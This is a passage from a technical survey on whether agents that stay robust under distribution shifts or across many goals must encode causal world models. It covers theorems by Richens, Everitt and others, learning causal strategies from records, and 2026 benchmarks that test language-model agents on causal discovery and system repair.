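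"Almost all" has the same meaning as in the causal hierarchy theorem. One exception is a problem in which X affects only how widely Y varies around zero, and utility rises in proportion to Y. Changing X then doesn't change the expected utility of any decision, so no one could learn from an agent's policy that X affects Y.

### How a bet reveals a causal effect

Suppose an agent bets on a variable Y that is either 0 or 1. It gains 1 if right and 0 if wrong, and it sees nothing before it bets. Y equals 1 with probability 0.8 if somebody sets X to 1, and with probability 0.6 if somebody sets X to 0. An observer who knows neither probability could announce each intervention on X and watch the agent bet. The agent would bet on Y = 1 both times, so she would learn only that both probabilities are at least one half.

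A mixture tells her more. She announces that with probability q somebody will set X to 1, and that with probability 1 − q somebody will force Y to be 0. Y then equals 1 with probability 0.8q, so the better bet is Y = 1 if 0.8q is more than 0.5, which means if q is more than 0.625. The observer tries different values of q, finds that the bet switches at 0.625, and calculates

P(Y = 1 | do(X = 1)) = 1 / (2 × 0.625) = 0.8.

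When she repeats the procedure with X set to 0, the bet switches at q = 0.833, which gives a probability of 0.6. The two probabilities differ, so X affects Y.

The observer can also leave X alone and mix only the undisturbed environment with the forced outcome. If the bet then switches at q = 0.769, Y ordinarily equals 1 with probability 0.65. This is an average of 0.8 and 0.6, weighted by how often X equals 1 and 0, so X must equal 1 a quarter of the time, which completes her causal model of X and Y without her having measured either variable.

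The same method works for any utility function. Let σ be the intervention of interest and d₁ the best decision under it. Let σ′ be an intervention that forces an outcome for which some other decision, d₂, is better. If the agent switches directly between these two decisions, then at the switch point

q × (advantage of d₁ over d₂ under σ) = (1 − q) × (advantage of d₂ over d₁ under σ′).

The observer knows the advantage under σ′, because σ′ leaves nothing uncertain and she knows the utility function. She can therefore solve for the advantage under σ, which depends on the unknown probabilities. In the example, 0.625 × 0.6 = 0.375 × 1, so the advantage under σ is 0.6, the difference between winning with probability 0.8 and winning with probability 0.2. Domain dependence guarantees that a suitable σ′ exists.

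In larger graphs, the observer works backwards from utility. She first finds the probabilities for the variables that utility depends on directly, then uses them to find the probabilities for the causes of those variables, and so on. To identify a variable's parents, she holds fixed all the variables that might affect it and changes them one at a time. The ones that make a difference are its parents.

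### When the agent makes mistakes

No real agent is optimal, so Richens and Everitt also prove a version for agents whose regret stays below some bound. In the betting example, an agent with regret up to 0.05 may choose either bet whenever the bets' expected utilities differ by no more than 0.05. With X set to 1, the difference is 1.6q − 1, so the agent can switch bets anywhere from q = 0.594 to q = 0.656. An observer who treats the switch point as exact will get an estimate of the probability between 0.76 and 0.84.

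| | True P(Y = 1) | Switch point with no regret | Switch point with regret up to 0.05 | Estimated P(Y = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X set to 1 | 0.8 | 0.625 | 0.594 to 0.656 | 0.76 to 0.84 |
| X set to 0 | 0.6 | 0.833 | 0.792 to 0.875 | 0.57 to 0.63 |

The two ranges of estimates are far apart, so the observer can still tell that X affects Y. In this example she can be certain of this as long as the regret bound is at most about 0.07. With a looser bound, the agent's mistakes alone could explain the difference between the switch points.

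In general, the errors in the reconstructed probabilities grow in proportion to regret when regret is small. The observer may miss arrows for weak effects, but she never adds a false one. Conversely, anyone with a slightly inaccurate causal model can compute policies whose regret is proportional to the inaccuracy, for any utility function over the same variables. Policies with low regret across all these shifts therefore contain the same information as an approximate causal model.

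Richens and Everitt tested the reconstruction on 1,000 randomly generated problems, each with a yes-or-no decision and two hidden yes-or-no variables, one of which affected the other. When the regret bound was 30% of the difference in expected utility between the two decisions, the procedure correctly identified which variable affected the other in about 90% of problems, compared with 50% for guessing. This suggests the procedure can tolerate some errors in the agent's decisions, but the problems were about as small as such problems can be. The researchers simulated the agents by calculating the best decisions from the true model and then adding mistakes. The experiment therefore tests whether an observer can recover a causal model from a robust agent, but not whether any trained system is robust enough.

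### Actions that change the environment

The restriction to decisions that do not affect the environment excludes most of what people mean by acting, including treating a patient or driving a car. Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025), in *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation*, prove that the conclusion holds without this restriction.

*Causal Discovery with Adaptable AI Agents* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2025), a shorter paper, works through an example. The agent's decision affects X, X may affect Y, and the agent gains by matching Y. The observer announces a mixture in which X is set to 0 with probability q, and otherwise Y is forced to 1. Setting X cuts it off from the agent's decision, so the agent is simply betting on Y. The agent switches its bet at q = 5/7, from which the observer calculates that Y equals 0 with probability 0.7 when X is set to 0. When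 X is set to 1, that probability is only 0.1, so X affects Y.

The shorter paper's procedure requires an optimal agent and an observer who already knows which variables the decision directly affects and what else affects those variables. The procedure then returns probabilities for every variable except the ones the decision directly affects. This is a significant gap if the question is what an agent has learned about the effects of its own actions.

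The full paper extends the result to problems with several agents and to sequences of decisions in which part of the state is hidden. Under some conditions, an observer could reconstruct the model of a shared environment from one robust agent, then use it to compute the best policies for the other agents.

### Many goals in one environment

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves a similar theorem for an agent that must pursue many different goals in an environment that never changes. The environment has finitely many states, and the agent sees the current state and can eventually get from any state to any other. A goal is a sequence of subgoals, such as reaching the kitchen and then switching on the dishwasher, or a choice between several such sequences. Its depth, n, is the number of subgoals in its longest sequence. For each goal up to some depth,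 the agent's probability of success must be at least 1 − δ times the highest possible probability.

The proof again relies on a choice between two bets. Suppose an observer wants to know how often a certain action in state s leads to state s′. She asks the agent to try the action ten times and lets it choose between two goals, reaching s′ at most r times or reaching it more than r times. If the true probability is 0.8, an optimal agent chooses "more than r" when r is 7 or less and "at most r" when r is 8 or more. The observer can infer from the switch at 8 that the probability is between about 0.74 and 0.84. More attempts would narrow this range.

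For a transition with probability p, the observer's error is at most

√( 2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

For a transition with probability p = 0.8, goals with a depth of 101 and an agent that succeeds at least 90% as often as possible, the error is at most 0.06. An agent that succeeds only a tenth as often as possible has a slightly smaller error bound if its goals have a depth of 1,001, so deeper goals can compensate for frequent failure. For a rare transition with probability 0.01, however, the first agent's error bound is 0.015, which is larger than the probability, so the agent could treat the transition as impossible and still meet the 90% standard.

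Richens and colleagues trained agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions, using experience gathered through random actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's premise. The observer's average error still shrank roughly in proportion to 1/√n as the agents learned to handle deeper goals. The theorem's worst-case condition may therefore be stricter than necessary for the reconstruction, at least in a small environment.

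They also show that an agent with only immediate goals needs no world model. To reach a goal on the next step, the agent only needs to know which action is most likely to succeed, not how likely it is to succeed. Such an agent's policy puts no limits on the transition probabilities.

The world model in this theorem predicts the next state from the current state and action, which is less information than a causal model contains. Suppose that at each step a plant's state consists of a valve setting and a pressure, and one of them affects the other within the step. A planner needs only the probability of each combination after each of its actions, and these probabilities can be the same whichever variable affects the other. The direction matters if the valve jams, because a jam changes the pressure only if the valve setting affects the pressure. Richens and colleagues conclude that adapting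 to changed environments requires strictly more causal knowledge than pursuing new goals in a familiar one.

### The good regulator theorem

The idea that control requires a model is much older. In 1970, Roger Conant and Ross Ashby published a theorem with the slogan that every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system. A regulator here is anything that acts to keep a system's outcomes steady, as a thermostat does with room temperature.

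Richens and colleagues argue that Conant and Ashby's theorem proves much less than its slogan suggests. Under several strong assumptions, a regulator that makes outcomes as predictable as possible must follow a deterministic policy, in which the state of the system determines the action. Conant and Ashby interpret this mapping from states to actions as a model. But a policy that takes the same action in every state is also deterministic, and it contains no information about the system.

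The newer theorems avoid this problem by making the agent's task harder. Domain dependence excludes problems in which one constant policy is always best. Goals with several steps exclude agents that need only the best immediate action. Their conclusion is also more substantial, because an observer can recover actual probabilities from the agent and use them to predict what happens after an intervention.

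### Random choices, hidden states and average performance

The 2025 theorem about goals covers only agents that never choose at random and always see the full state. Two papers from 2026 relax both conditions.

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) shows that a random policy still reveals the transition probabilities if δ is below one half. Above that level, an agent could choose between any two options by coin toss and reveal nothing. The paper also shows that much simpler goals suffice for deterministic agents. The observer asks whether the agent would rather aim for a run of successes or a run of failures. If the agent prefers seven failures in a row to one success, but one success to eight failures in a row, then the probability of success is between about 0.19 and 0.20.

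The result for hidden states applies even in a world where every state looks the same to the agent. Cifuentes explains that this is possible because the goals refer to the true states, so the agent can achieve one without noticing. In the proof, an optimal policy makes one real choice at the start and then moves at random until it happens to complete the required steps, which works because there is no penalty for taking a long time. The agent needs only the relevant probability and enough arithmetic to see which goal is easier. If the goals referred to what the agent observes, an optimal agent in such a world would need no knowledge of the hidden states.

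Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, requires the agent to do well only on average, rather than on every task. Suppose an agent chooses between two bets that win with probabilities 0.8 and 0.2, and regret is the share of the best achievable success rate that it loses. Each percentage point of probability on the worse bet then adds 0.75 percentage points of regret, so an agent with 5% regret can choose the worse bet at most 6.7% of the time. If the bets win with probabilities 0.51 and 0.49, the agent could always choose the worse one and have less than 4% regret. Low average regret therefore guarantees that the agent distinguishes clear cases, but guarantees little about close ones. This is enough for an observer to recover approximate transition probabilities in a fully visible environment, again with more precision for deeper goals.

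When the state is hidden, different mechanisms can produce the same observations, so Nayebi's theorem concerns the agent's memory rather than the underlying transition probabilities. Suppose a test succeeds with probability 0.8 after one history and 0.2 after another. An agent with the same memory after both histories must bet the same way each time, so on average it puts half its probability on the worse bet and has a regret of 37.5%. To have lower average regret, it must have different memories after the two histories. This conclusion is weaker than Cifuentes's, but it applies to goals whose success the agent could observe, which makes it more relevant to real systems.

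Tasks may come from several regimes, which are contexts in the sense used for the clinic. If the regimes call for different bets, low regret also requires internal states that vary with the regime, so the agent has to retain information about which regime it is in. Nayebi likens persistent states of this kind to basic functions of emotion, which is a stronger reading than the mathematics supports.

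Nayebi also identifies a limit on what an observer can recover. If choosing an action amounts to intervening, the reconstructed probabilities describe the effects of the agent's actions, which belong to the second level of Pearl's ladder. Even a perfect reconstruction does not in general determine counterfactuals, just as a perfect trial could not show how a particular untreated patient would have fared with treatment. The exception is a deterministic environment, where the state and action determine what happens next. Richens and Everitt also reach only the second level, so no theorem in this family shows that competent agents must know counterfactuals.

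### An agent that nobody tells about the change

A common objection to the theorem about shifts is that it assumes the agent is told exactly what has changed. The agent in the betting example observes nothing, yet its bet depends on q, so it must learn about the intervention by some route outside the causal graph. Real agents usually have to work out what has changed from what they observe.

Richens and Everitt reply that adapting to an unknown shift is strictly harder than adapting to a known one. An agent that does well without being told the shift would do equally well if told, because it could ignore the message, so the theorem applies to it too. The theorem also applies to an agent that guesses the shift from its observations and acts on the guess, as long as its regret stays low.

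This reply is logically sound, but it leaves fewer agents that meet the premise. Suppose an agent bets on Y without observing anything or being told about the intervention. It must follow the same policy whether Y has been forced to 0 or 1, so its regret is at least 0.5 in one of the two cases, even if it bets at random. Such an agent can't be robust, so the theorem implies nothing about what it knows. The theorem can apply to an agent that isn't told about interventions only if the agent's observations reveal enough about every shift for it to choose well.

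*Planning under Distribution Shifts with Causal POMDPs* (2026) describes how an agent could plan without being told how its environment has shifted. A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is a sequential decision problem in which the agent does not see the whole state. The agent keeps a joint probability distribution over the hidden state and the possible shifts, which it updates as it goes. For problems with a fixed number of steps, the value of the best plan still has the mathematical form that standard planning methods rely on. This shows that a causal model remains useful when the shift is unknown, but since the planner has the model from the start, it does not show that an agent needs one.

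### A model in the behaviour or in the agent

A deeper objection is that the theorems may not show that the agent has "learned" a causal model. They prove that an observer could calculate one from the agent's policies. This is capture in the behavioural sense, which even a lookup table can achieve, and it leaves open whether the agent represents the model internally. Similarly, in decision theory, an economist can calculate a utility function from someone's choices among gambles if those choices are consistent enough, but this does not show that the person has stored a utility function and consults it.

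The researchers largely accept this. Richens and Everitt describe the policy as "informationally equivalent" to a causal model. Richens and colleagues write that their theorem proves the policy encodes a world model, but not that the agent uses the model to plan or in any deeper sense knows what it contains.

The reconstruction also depends on the observer's choice of variables. A doctor might describe patients in terms of diet, heart disease and life expectancy, while a physiologist might use salt intake, blood pressure and the stiffness of arteries. Each could in principle obtain a causal graph in their own terms from the same robust agent. At most one of these graphs could match the agent's internal representation exactly, and perhaps neither would. Finding suitable variables in raw data is a separate problem, which other methods address.

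There is still some reason to expect internal causal structure. Suppose an environment has 20 yes-or-no variables, each with at most two parents. A causal model needs at most 80 probabilities. A table of best decisions needs a separate entry for every combination of variables that somebody might fix at 0, fix at 1 or leave alone, which is about 3.5 billion entries even without mixtures. A network of limited size that handled all these cases could not store the table, so it would have to compute its decisions from something more compact. That could be the causal model, but another compact method might give the same decisions, and only tests on the network's internals could tell them apart.

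An observer can apply the behavioural result to a system whose weights are secret, because it requires only the system's decisions. The result also differs from older theorems, such as Leonard Savage's, which show that an agent with consistent preferences acts as if it held certain beliefs. Richens and colleagues point out that such beliefs may have nothing to do with the real environment, whereas the policy of an agent that succeeds at many goals must reflect how the environment works. They add that their procedure can also recover an agent's beliefs. If the agent's plans are nearly optimal according to its own world model, the procedure returns that model, even if the model is wrong.

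### What competence requires and what training provides

All these theorems assume a competent agent, and none shows that training produces one. Richens and Everitt argue that training across many environments gives an agent an incentive to learn a causal model, because otherwise it cannot keep its regret low in all of them. They add that, even with this incentive, the agent cannot learn the model if the training data do not identify it.

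This makes the theorem compatible with the causal hierarchy theorem. Together, the two theorems imply that any limit on what an agent can learn about causes from its training data also limits how robust it can be. For example, the valve log fits both engineers' models, so a learner with no other information cannot know whether the valve affects the pressure. An agent robust to every shift would have to know this, so no method of training on the log alone can guarantee such an agent, however large the network.

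Even incomplete data from changed conditions can relax the limit. Suppose somebody disturbs the pressure for a week while the plant records only the valve. If the valve's usual pattern changes, the pressure must affect the valve. Richens and Everitt make this point about a classifier that receives unlabelled examples from new conditions.

The failures of trained systems are also consistent with the theorem. The CoinRun agents ran past the coin when it moved, so they did not have low regret under that intervention, and the theorem implies nothing about what they had learned. The theorem would be false only if an agent did well under every required shift and an observer still could not reconstruct the causal model.

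For the same reason, it is hard to use the theorem to argue that an existing system has learned a causal model. Someone would have to show that the system copes with interventions on every variable that matters, including mixtures of interventions. Richens and Everitt expect that an agent robust to fewer shifts would reveal part of the model, but they do not prove it. In the betting example, an agent that always bets on Y = 1 has zero regret under every intervention on X, because the probability that Y = 1 stays above one half. The agent would get a perfect score on a test that varied only X, although it has learned nothing about whether X affects Y.

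## The view that models can learn to find causes by experiment

An operator can find out whether the valve affects the pressure, without a longer log, by closing the valve during randomly chosen hours and checking whether high pressure becomes less common. A model that could operate the valve and had learned to experiment this way could also find out, even if its training data included nothing about this plant, because it would have learned a general method for finding causes.

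Dasgupta and colleagues (2019) showed that causal reasoning can emerge from meta-reinforcement learning, in which an agent practises on many related tasks and learns a method for handling new ones. These agents choose their own actions during training. In *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023) asked whether a model could learn such a method from records alone, as a student might from a textbook describing other people's experiments.

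### Learning from somebody else's experiments

Suppose the training data consist of many episodes, each with a new causal graph. In every episode an expert sets each variable in turn and sees what changes. The expert then receives a goal, such as making one variable as large as possible, and takes the best action. A model then learns from these records by behavioural cloning.

The experimenting half of this behaviour is easy to imitate because the sequence of actions is the same for every graph, so the model should also carry it out on a graph it has not seen. By the end, its memory holds the result of an intervention on every variable. If effects are linear and there is little noise, those results determine the graph. For example, suppose that raising A by 1 raises B by 2 and C by 6, that raising B by 1 raises C by 3 and does not change A, and that changing C affects neither. The chain A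 → B → C accounts for all of A's effect on C, since 2 × 3 = 6. If raising A by 1 had raised C by 7, there would also have to be a direct arrow from A to C with a strength of 1.

The best action now depends only on information the model has. Learning to choose it from examples is an ordinary prediction problem, and Lampinen and colleagues conclude that nothing rules out success in principle. Experiments are needed to test whether a network would generalise to new graphs.

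None of this conflicts with the causal hierarchy theorem, which concerns data collected without interventions. These records describe an expert's interventions, and the model collects more interventional data once deployed. Lampinen and colleagues compare the records to a scientific paper, whose experimental data remain interventional even for people who only read it.

The argument requires the expert to rely only on information that is also available to the model. An expert who already knew the causal graph could skip the experiments and take the best action immediately. That expert's records would contain good actions without the evidence behind them, and a model trained on those records would have no experiments to copy.

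### A causal link that never occurs in training

To test the argument, Lampinen and colleagues built an environment with five variables, A to E. Each episode had a new causal graph with new link strengths and noise levels. The agent could set any one variable to 4 or −4 at each step. It explored for five steps and then had to make a specified variable as large as possible. The expert began with a random variable, worked through the rest in order, and then chose the best action for the goal.

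The training data included 1,277 different graph shapes, and D did not affect E in any of them, even indirectly. D and E could still be correlated through common causes. In the test, D was the main influence on E, and the goal was to maximise E. In one condition, D was the best variable to set. In another, D lay on the path to E, but setting one of D's causes could work better.

A model could have fitted the training data perfectly with a rule never to act on D when the goal was to raise E. The network had a separate input and action for each variable, so its design did not imply that D works like the others.

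The trained agents nevertheless earned close to the highest possible reward in both conditions. Some simpler strategies also earn a good deal, so the researchers compared the agents' choices with four of them:

- *Highest value*: repeat whichever exploratory action gave the goal variable its highest value.
- *Largest change*: repeat the action that changed the goal variable most, with the sign flipped if the change was downwards.
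- *Total correlation*: set the variable with the steepest regression slope against the goal variable, fitting each variable separately.
- *Partial correlation*: do the same, but control for all the other variables.

A simplified case shows how the heuristics that use the experiments can go wrong. This environment adds up a variable's inputs and shrinks a negative total to a fifth of its size. Suppose A affects E with strength 1, B affects E with strength −1.5, and everything else is at zero. During exploration the agent sets A to 4, which makes E equal to 4, and sets B to 4, which makes E equal to −6 × 0.2 = −1.2. Both heuristics would set A to 4 again. An agent that has worked out the mechanism would set B to −4, which makes E equal to 6.

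On both training and test graphs, the agents' choices matched the optimal choices significantly more often than those of any heuristic. This is good evidence that the agents used the results of their experiments consistently with the graph, but it does not show how the network represented the graph internally.

Agents that trained and acted without an exploration phase did much worse than agents that could experiment. Agents that could only watch undisturbed samples did better than those without exploration, but still much worse than agents that could experiment. Generalisation to the new link weakened when the agents trained on 428 graph shapes instead of 1,277, and with 195 it was poor and the agents overfitted. This variety in training may explain why these agents avoided the error of the CoinRun agents, which had only ever seen the coin at the end of the level. D never affected E in training,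 but the agents had seen many other pairs of variables both with and without a causal link, so they could have learned a general rule.

### Choosing which variables to test

Setting every variable in turn is impractical when there are thousands, and scientists usually have some idea of which ones matter. Lampinen and colleagues therefore made a version with ten variables, only five of which were connected in each episode. A cue marked those five, and the expert experimented only on them.

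The researchers kept some sets of five variables out of the training data, along with some causal links. When tested on the new sets, the agents soon learned to set each relevant variable exactly once and leave the others alone. They then used the results successfully, and again matched the optimal policy more closely than the heuristics. The right experiments differed from anything in the data, so the agents were doing more than copying a fixed sequence. But the cue identified which variables to test, which a researcher facing an unfamiliar system usually has to work out.

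### What explanations add

Another set of experiments used a game with images, in which objects differed in colour, shape and texture. In each episode, the agent earned a reward for picking up the object that was unique in one of these features, but it wasn't told which feature. It could first use a magic wand to change an object's features, then pick up an object that this had made unique and see whether it earned a reward. In the final round it had no wand and faced several objects, each unique in a different feature.

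During training, some agents also had to predict short explanations, such as a statement that the hidden feature was shape and that this object was the only square one. These agents learned the game and generalised much better than those that saw only the expert's actions.

Explanations had a more surprising effect when the data were not enough to identify the cause. In one version, the rewarded object was always unique in colour, shape and texture, so the data fitted three rules equally well. When the unique colour, shape and texture later belonged to different objects, agents that had learned to predict explanations about shape chose the uniquely shaped one, and agents with explanations about colour or texture chose by those features.

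Lampinen and colleagues suggest that explanations could give a learner the reference to the world outside the data that Pearl says it needs. The experiment supports this, but the same records led to three different policies depending on the explanations. The causal information therefore came from whoever wrote the explanations, much as it came from the human teacher who marked the relevant objects for the coffee-making robot. A false explanation would presumably have affected the policy just as much.

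The researchers then turned the game into text for Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters trained only to predict the next word. The prompt gave four example games in which only two of the three features mattered. The fifth game depended on the third feature. If the examples included explanations and step-by-step reasoning, and the model could write its own, it generalised to the new feature. Without explanations and reasoning, it could do reasonably well on the familiar features but not on the new one.

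This test is weaker evidence of experimental skill than the one with five variables. The researchers chose the best of ten prompts for each condition, based on performance on the familiar features, and the examples always showed tests of colour, shape and texture in that order. When the examples instead ended as soon as the answer had been found, the model did worse, and drastically worse if texture was the new feature, because none of the examples then included a test of texture.

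### What Lampinen and colleagues concede

Lampinen and colleagues expect models that also train by acting to develop more reliable causal strategies than models that train only on records, partly because an expert's correct actions do not teach a learner how to recover from mistakes. They mention that Kosoy and colleagues found that behavioural cloning performed poorly on a related causal task, and that another imitation method did somewhat better, but only when forced to explore.

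Their graphs were also small and had no feedback loops, the number of possible experiments was limited, and each network had exactly the right inputs and outputs for its task. They leave open whether the approach would work in practice without these simplifications. Confounding also remains a problem whenever the agent cannot run the experiment that would resolve it.

The argument nonetheless weakens the claim that language models can only recite causal facts. Their training text includes scientific papers, debugging sessions and many other accounts of people intervening, seeing what happens and explaining it. If models learned the general method from that text, they should be able to find causes in a system that nobody has described. Several benchmarks from 2026 test this by giving language-model agents an invented system and a limited number of experiments.

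### Crystals in an invented laboratory

*CausaLab* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) puts agents in a simulated laboratory with two crystals. Properties such as temperature, radiation and conductivity affect one another and a crystal's resonance frequency, according to a structural causal model that changes each episode. The agent receives some earlier measurements and may experiment on one crystal. It must then predict the frequency of the other crystal, which obeys the same equations but has different property values. It must also state the causal graph and the equation for frequency.

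An experiment here changes a property's baseline, but the property's causes still affect it. If temperature equals a baseline plus twice the radiation, and radiation is 10, then using the temperature control to set the baseline to 30 produces a temperature of 50. The intervention do(temperature = 30) would instead hold the temperature at 30.

Yang and colleagues score the graph by its F1 score, which is the harmonic mean of two shares: how many of the arrows the agent states are correct, and how many of the true arrows it states. A perfect graph scores 1. With six variables, GPT-5.2-high, which is older than the GPT-6 models now in use, had these results:

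| Earlier measurements | Experiments | Frequency predicted correctly | F1 for the graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0 | 92% | 0.47 |
| 5 | 0 | 90% | 0.47 |
| 5 | 20 | 80% | 0.80 |
| 0 | 20 | 82% | 0.31 |

With measurements alone, the model predicted frequency very well, but its F1 score for recovering the causal graph was below 0.5. Its errors were omissions. In the 20-measurement condition, every arrow it stated was correct and it found all the direct causes of frequency, but it stated only about a third of the true arrows. Those were enough to predict frequency, which does not influence any other property in these episodes. Its direct causes are also all visible, so an equation fitted to the measurements is the right causal equation. The prediction required little information about how the other properties affect one another.

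Experiments filled in much of the remaining graph, but only when combined with earlier measurements. The experiments did not improve the predictions. Yang and colleagues tested up to 50 graphs in each condition, so a difference of ten percentage points is about five graphs.

They also tested whether someone else's experiments would work as well as the agent's own. They gave a weaker model, GPT-5-mini, a series of well-chosen interventions and their results instead of letting it experiment. On graphs with four variables, its accuracy in predicting frequency rose from 48% to 90%, but its graph score fell from 0.79 to 0.73. The model used the experiments mainly as extra data for fitting the equation.

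Agents often stopped too soon. GPT-5-mini left about half its experiments unused, in both successful and failed attempts. In the failed attempts, its final equations typically contradicted measurements it had already collected. Requiring it to check its hypothesis against those measurements before answering raised its accuracy on four variables from 48% to 60%. The model failed to use the evidence it had, and running more experiments would not by itself correct that.

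Deb, Shah and Krishnan (2026), in *Active Causal Discovery Benchmark*, found less benefit from experiments. Their systems had four to seven variables and random noise, and each experiment returned only 10 to 25 samples. They compared two language models with the PC algorithm, a standard method that infers parts of a graph from independences in the data. With experiments available, a simple rule chose interventions for the algorithm in order to settle the directions it could not infer. The F1 scores below count an arrow only if its direction is right:

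| | Records only | With experiments |
|---|---|---|
| PC algorithm | 13.6% | 42.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 36.1% | 31.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 22.6% | 22.9% |

A random graph would score 23.6%, so GPT-5.4 did no better than chance by this measure. Experiments tripled the algorithm's score, so they contained usable information about directions, but neither language model improved with them. The algorithm was usually right about the few arrows it stated, while the language models stated more and were wrong more often.

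The contrast with GPT-5.2-high's improvement may have to do with noise. In the crystal laboratory, one experiment can show exactly how much a property changes. With only a few noisy samples, an agent must judge whether a difference is real. Giving the models statistical tools did not help, as they ran more tests but intervened less and stated fewer arrows.

### Fifteen experiments to repair a system

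The most demanding of these benchmarks is ACED-REPAIR, one of two sets of tasks in *ACED* (Chen, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026). An agent has to find out why the output of a production system, such as a greenhouse or a data centre, has dropped, and recommend a fix. It can measure 26 signals and adjust about 25 controls. Some controls act on the cause of the problem, some relieve its symptoms, some do harm and others do nothing. The names are realistic, but the benchmark assigns the causal roles at random, so the agent cannot rely on what it has read about greenhouses.

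The agent may run up to 15 experiments, each on 400 units of the system. In each experiment it can set any combination of controls to any values. It may also analyse the data with Python. At each turn it sees only the latest result and its notes from the previous turn, but its code can use all the stored data.

To score a recommended fix, the benchmark simulates it on the true model. If U(a) is the expected value of the true objective after fix *a*, U(∅) its value if nobody does anything, and U(a*) its value after the best fix that an extensive search could find, the score is

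B(a) = (U(a) − U(∅)) / (U(a*) − U(∅)),

or zero if that is negative. A fix passes if it scores at least 0.9. The agent must also explain the problem by naming a signal that marks the hidden cause, listing the signals that merely correlate with the output, and giving the direction of each important control's effect. The benchmark accepts an answer only if both the fix and the explanation pass.

GPT-6 Astra's answers were accepted in 43% of cases, GPT-6.1 Sol's in 32% and Claude Opus 5.5's in 17%. Gemini 3.1 Pro and all the open-weight models were below 4%. These figures are averages, and GPT-6.1 Sol's score varied across three runs on the same 54 systems, from 43% to 22% to 31%.

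Each system has one of nine causal structures, chosen so that a fix based on correlations alone will usually fail. The table gives the percentage of systems for which each model found a working fix, whether or not it could explain the problem:

| Structure | Difficulty | Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.1 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confounded chain | A signal that only correlates with output looks like its cause | 53 | 61 | 61 |
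| Selection | The records leave out some units in a misleading way | 58 | 56 | 50 |
| Confounded reversal | The correlation points in the wrong direction | 38 | 56 | 39 |
| Instrument only | The cause is hidden, and only one control reaches it | 65 | 83 | 61 |
| Surrogate trap | One control improves the reported output but not the true objective | 72 | 78 | 72 |
| Dose window | Too much is as bad as too little | 37 | 72 | 61 |
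| Competing causes | Two independent causes each explain part of the loss | 2 | 6 | 0 |
| Synergy pair | Two controls work mainly in combination | 3 | 61 | 50 |
| Hidden subtype | One treatment helps some units and harms others, and there is a second cause | 0 | 6 | 0 |

The figures for Opus 5.5 come from 60 systems of each kind. Those for the GPT models come from three runs on only six systems of each kind, so 6% means one success in 18 attempts.

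Models often solve the "instrument only" structure. In one example, a greenhouse gives its plants about 12.1 pulses of irrigation a day, but the best setting is 25.6. The wrong setting makes micronutrients unavailable, which damages the plants' leaves and lowers the yield. The agent can measure dead leaf tissue but not micronutrient availability. Soil moisture and canopy temperature correlate with yield only because a hidden difference between groups of plants affects all three. Several treatments relieve the leaf damage without removing its cause.

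An agent can solve this by changing one control at a time. When it raises only irrigation, the yield goes up, which rules out the explanation that irrigation merely accompanies good yields. It then has to find the right amount. At 25.6 pulses, the weekly yield of a typical unit rises from about 690 to 1,040 grams per square metre. On these figures, a fix needs to reach about 1,005 grams to pass, so an agent that found the right control but set it far too low would fail.

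The same approach fails when there is a hidden subtype. Suppose a treatment raises output by 20 in half of the units and lowers it by 20 in the other half, and correcting a separate problem would raise output by 10 in every unit. An experiment that treats all 400 units finds an average effect of zero, so the treatment looks useless. The agent has to split the results by a signal that distinguishes the two groups and recommend treatment for only the group it helps, which raises average output by 10. It also has to find and correct the separate problem. If the effects add up, doing both raises average output by 20, so doing only one scores 0.5.

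No model did this reliably. In three episodes, Opus 5.5 found exactly the right policy for the two groups but left out the fix for the other cause. Competing causes present a similar difficulty, because the agent has to suspect that something else is still wrong even after it finds something that works.

### Where the investigations fail

The benchmark includes the true model, so Chen and colleagues could score every experiment as if it were the agent's final recommendation. In the first run, both GPT-6 models tested an important control on its own in more than 90% of systems, and tested the controls in the right direction nearly as often. But they tried a complete working fix in only about half of the systems. Their unsuccessful answers usually lacked a second control or had the wrong dose. Opus 5.5 had trouble at an earlier step, testing an important control on its own in only 59% of systems.

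Across all 12 models, agents that had tried a working fix recommended it 95% of the time. Recognising success was therefore much easier than finding the experiment that would produce it. Explaining the success was harder still, and agents gave a correct causal account for only 55% of the working fixes.

A simple script ranks the controls by their correlation with output, tests the top three in both directions and then searches for the best dose. It fixed about 51% of the systems, compared with 53% for GPT-6 Astra. The script could not explain the problems well, and it never solved systems with competing causes or hidden subtypes. But its success shows that an agent can repair many of these systems with a fixed routine and no general understanding of experimental design.

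The script also had the advantage of keeping all its data in memory. When the researchers let GPT-6 Astra see its whole conversation, it fixed 65% of the systems, up from 50% in its first run, and its acceptance rate rose from 41% to 56%. Some of its failures therefore came from losing track of results. Opus 5.5's acceptance rate rose from 17% to 30% when the researchers raised its limit to 30 experiments.

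Agents do much better when someone else supplies the causal question. The other set of tasks, ACED-QUERY, includes yes-or-no questions about a hidden system, such as whether one named variable affects another. The agent can request records or experiments before answering. Claude Sonnet 5.5 answered every question correctly, and Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored between 96% and 100%, depending on how the researchers set up the agent. GPT-6 Astra reached at most 94%. Guessing without data gives about 50%.

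Gemini 3.1 Pro could thus answer nearly any causal question it was given, but almost never repaired a system. This suggests that deciding what to ask is a separate skill from finding the answer. However, the repair tasks also have more variables, require a suitable dose and often need several changes at once, so the comparison doesn't isolate that skill. GPT-6 Astra made the best repairs but scored lower on the supplied questions than several models that repaired far less.

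### Choosing experiments or reading results

In *Causal Discovery Bench*, Liu, Peng and colleagues (2026) try to separate these skills more directly. Their agents must find the direct causes of an outcome among variables with meaningless names. Records and experiments both cost money, and experiments cost more.

The task requires what Liu and colleagues call controlled experiments, in which the agent changes one candidate cause and holds all the others fixed. Suppose that X affects the outcome only through Z. If the agent changes X and lets Z vary, the outcome changes, so X looks like a direct cause. If the agent holds Z fixed while it changes X, the outcome stays the same.

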